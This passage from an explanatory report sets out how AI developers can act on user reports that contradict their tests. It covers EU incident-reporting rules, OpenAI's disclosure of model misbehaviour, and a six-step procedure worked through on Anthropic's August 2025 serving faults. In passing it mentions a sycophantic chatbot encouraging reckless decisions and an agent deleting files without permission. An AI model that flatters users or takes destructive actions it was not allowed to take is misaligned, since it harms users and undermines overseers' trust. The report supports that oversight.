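European rules take a similar approach. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers submit a safety report before releasing a model and update it as the risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that developers who sign up must track serious incidents, report them without undue delay and correct the cause throughout a model's life. Under *Recital 115* of the AI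 Act, developers should tell the authorities about possible corrective measures if an incident happens despite their efforts to prevent it.

OpenAI adopted a broader rule on disclosure in September 2026, after outsiders revealed several incidents before the company did. Employees can now flag unauthorised behaviour by a model for investigation, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* that an incident can qualify for publication even if it did no harm and isn't part of a pattern. OpenAI published six cases and fairly warned that they don't indicate how often models misbehave, since the reports give no total to compare them with.

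OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another change since the Hugging Face incident. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. At each stage, reviewers can consider what people saw at the previous one.

Most of these rules cover severe harm. A sycophantic chatbot or a forgetful programming tool would rarely meet the definition of a serious incident, yet such faults can affect millions of people. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that developers prepare in advance to correct a model after release, but it too focuses on catastrophic risks. Developers therefore need a separate procedure for ordinary reports.

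### A procedure for reports that contradict the tests

The following six steps would suit most developers, and companies that build products on someone else's model could use most of them too. The faults of August 2025 show how the steps would work, though the steps are much easier to apply in hindsight.

#### 1. Classify the report

One saved conversation may be more useful than a hundred vague complaints. Whoever handles a user's report should record the product, model and version, when the problem happened, and what the user saw. They should also separate events from impressions and note how bad the harm would be if the report were true.

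In early August 2025, most reports would have been recorded as "worse answers", with moderate harm and no known cause. Anthropic could have asked those users for permission to examine the sessions they reported. Reports after 25 August described errors such as a Thai word in the middle of an English reply, which anyone can verify and which taste or bad luck cannot explain. One saved example should have been enough for Anthropic to move straight to deciding whether to roll back.

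#### 2. Try to reproduce it

Testers trying to reproduce a problem that users report should use the public version of the system and repeat the attempt many times. A failed attempt counts against the report only if it would probably have succeeded had the report been true.

An engineer who resent a user's question in a new session in early August had a 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, so she would almost certainly have received a normal reply whether or not the user was right. She would have learned far more by continuing the user's session, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. She could also have sent the question to each type of server.

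Some faults are hard to reproduce in tests. Anthropic found that a fault in how a model chose the next word came and went depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

#### 3. Check whether any test covers it

Developers can check whether a test detects the kind of problem users report by running it on a version of the system they have deliberately broken in that way. If the score hardly changes, even a high score on that test is not grounds for dismissing the complaint.

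Anthropic could have checked whether a benchmark detected the fault by sending the whole benchmark to the wrong type of server. If the score had stayed the same, the benchmark could not detect the fault. A drop would have shown that it could, but that it was not encountering the fault in normal operation. Running the benchmark through the same route as users' requests would have fixed that. The company later developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones.

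This step would also have shown OpenAI that good results on its release tests were no reason to overrule the testers about sycophancy, because none of those tests specifically measured it.

#### 4. Sample real use

A useful check is to draw a random sample of what users receive and compare it between groups, such as servers, versions, or the weeks before and after a change. METR's maintainers found faults this way that automated tests had missed. If privacy rules prevent staff from reading conversations, they can often still count ratings.

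Suppose that users give a thumbs-down to 1% of normal replies and 3% of replies from the wrong servers. Out of 100,000 rated replies, 800 come from the wrong servers:

| Server | Rated replies | Thumbs-down expected without the fault | Thumbs-down with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right type | 99,200 | 992 | 992 |
| Wrong type | 800 | 8 | 24 |
| **All** | **100,000** | **1,000** | **1,016** |

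The total rises by 16, which nobody would notice, because chance alone often moves it by 30 or more. But chance would produce 24 thumbs-down in a group where we expect 8 less than once in 100,000 times. Even if the company compared a hundred such groups, this result would deserve immediate investigation. These rates are invented, and the method works only if the company records which server answered each request.

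#### 5. Decide on a rollback before the cause is known

A developer that waits until it understands a fault leaves users exposed to it in the meantime. Rolling back straight away is worthwhile when:

probability that the report is right × harm per day × days until the investigation ends > cost of the rollback

The cost should include losing the benefits of the update for those days. If a fault would do £50,000 of harm a day, the investigation will take five days and a rollback costs £10,000, it is worth rolling back even if there is only a 5% chance that the report is right. How much proof the developer needs therefore depends on the severity:

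| If the report is true | Example | What to do before the cause is known |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could die or suffer a permanent loss | An agent deletes files without permission | Stop or roll back after one credible report |
| Many people could come to harm without noticing | A chatbot encourages reckless decisions | Roll back once a second source, such as a tester, agrees |
| Users lose time or money | A programming tool makes more mistakes | Reverse any recent change that is cheap to undo, and investigate the rest |
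| Users dislike the style | Replies are too long | Keep the update and record the complaint |

The faults of August 2025 mostly belong in the third row. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic could have reversed that day's traffic change first and looked for an explanation afterwards. This would have avoided most of the peak two days later but left the original fault in 0.8% of requests. A large company makes many changes in a day, so Anthropic might have had to reverse several before finding the right one.

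A fall in complaints after the reversal would not prove that the change had caused them, because complaints tend to fall after a peak anyway. To find out, Anthropic could have reversed the change for a random half of its traffic and compared the two halves for a few hours. Leaving the other half exposed would be acceptable for a fault that wastes time, but not for one that could injure somebody.

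The corrupted replies ended on 28 August for two Opus models but continued until 2 September for Sonnet 4. If Anthropic had reversed the faulty settings everywhere as soon as it found trouble in one model, Sonnet 4's users might have avoided those five extra days. Anthropic did act before it was certain about the third fault, rolling back the change in Sonnet 4 even though it could not reproduce the fault there.

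#### 6. Add a test

Developers should turn the user's report into a test and run it on both versions to confirm that the broken one fails and the repaired one passes. Otherwise, they can't know whether the test would have caught the fault. They should also rerun the older tests, because a repair can cause new faults. The third fault appeared after Anthropic removed a temporary fix from December 2024 that had been hiding a deeper problem.

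Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and began running quality evaluations on its live systems. These were good responses to the faults of 2025, but the problems of spring 2026 came from the product's settings and instructions, and users were again the first to notice. A developer should record who discovers each confirmed fault. If users keep finding most faults before tests detect them, the developer should start investigating after fewer complaints, even when the scores look good.
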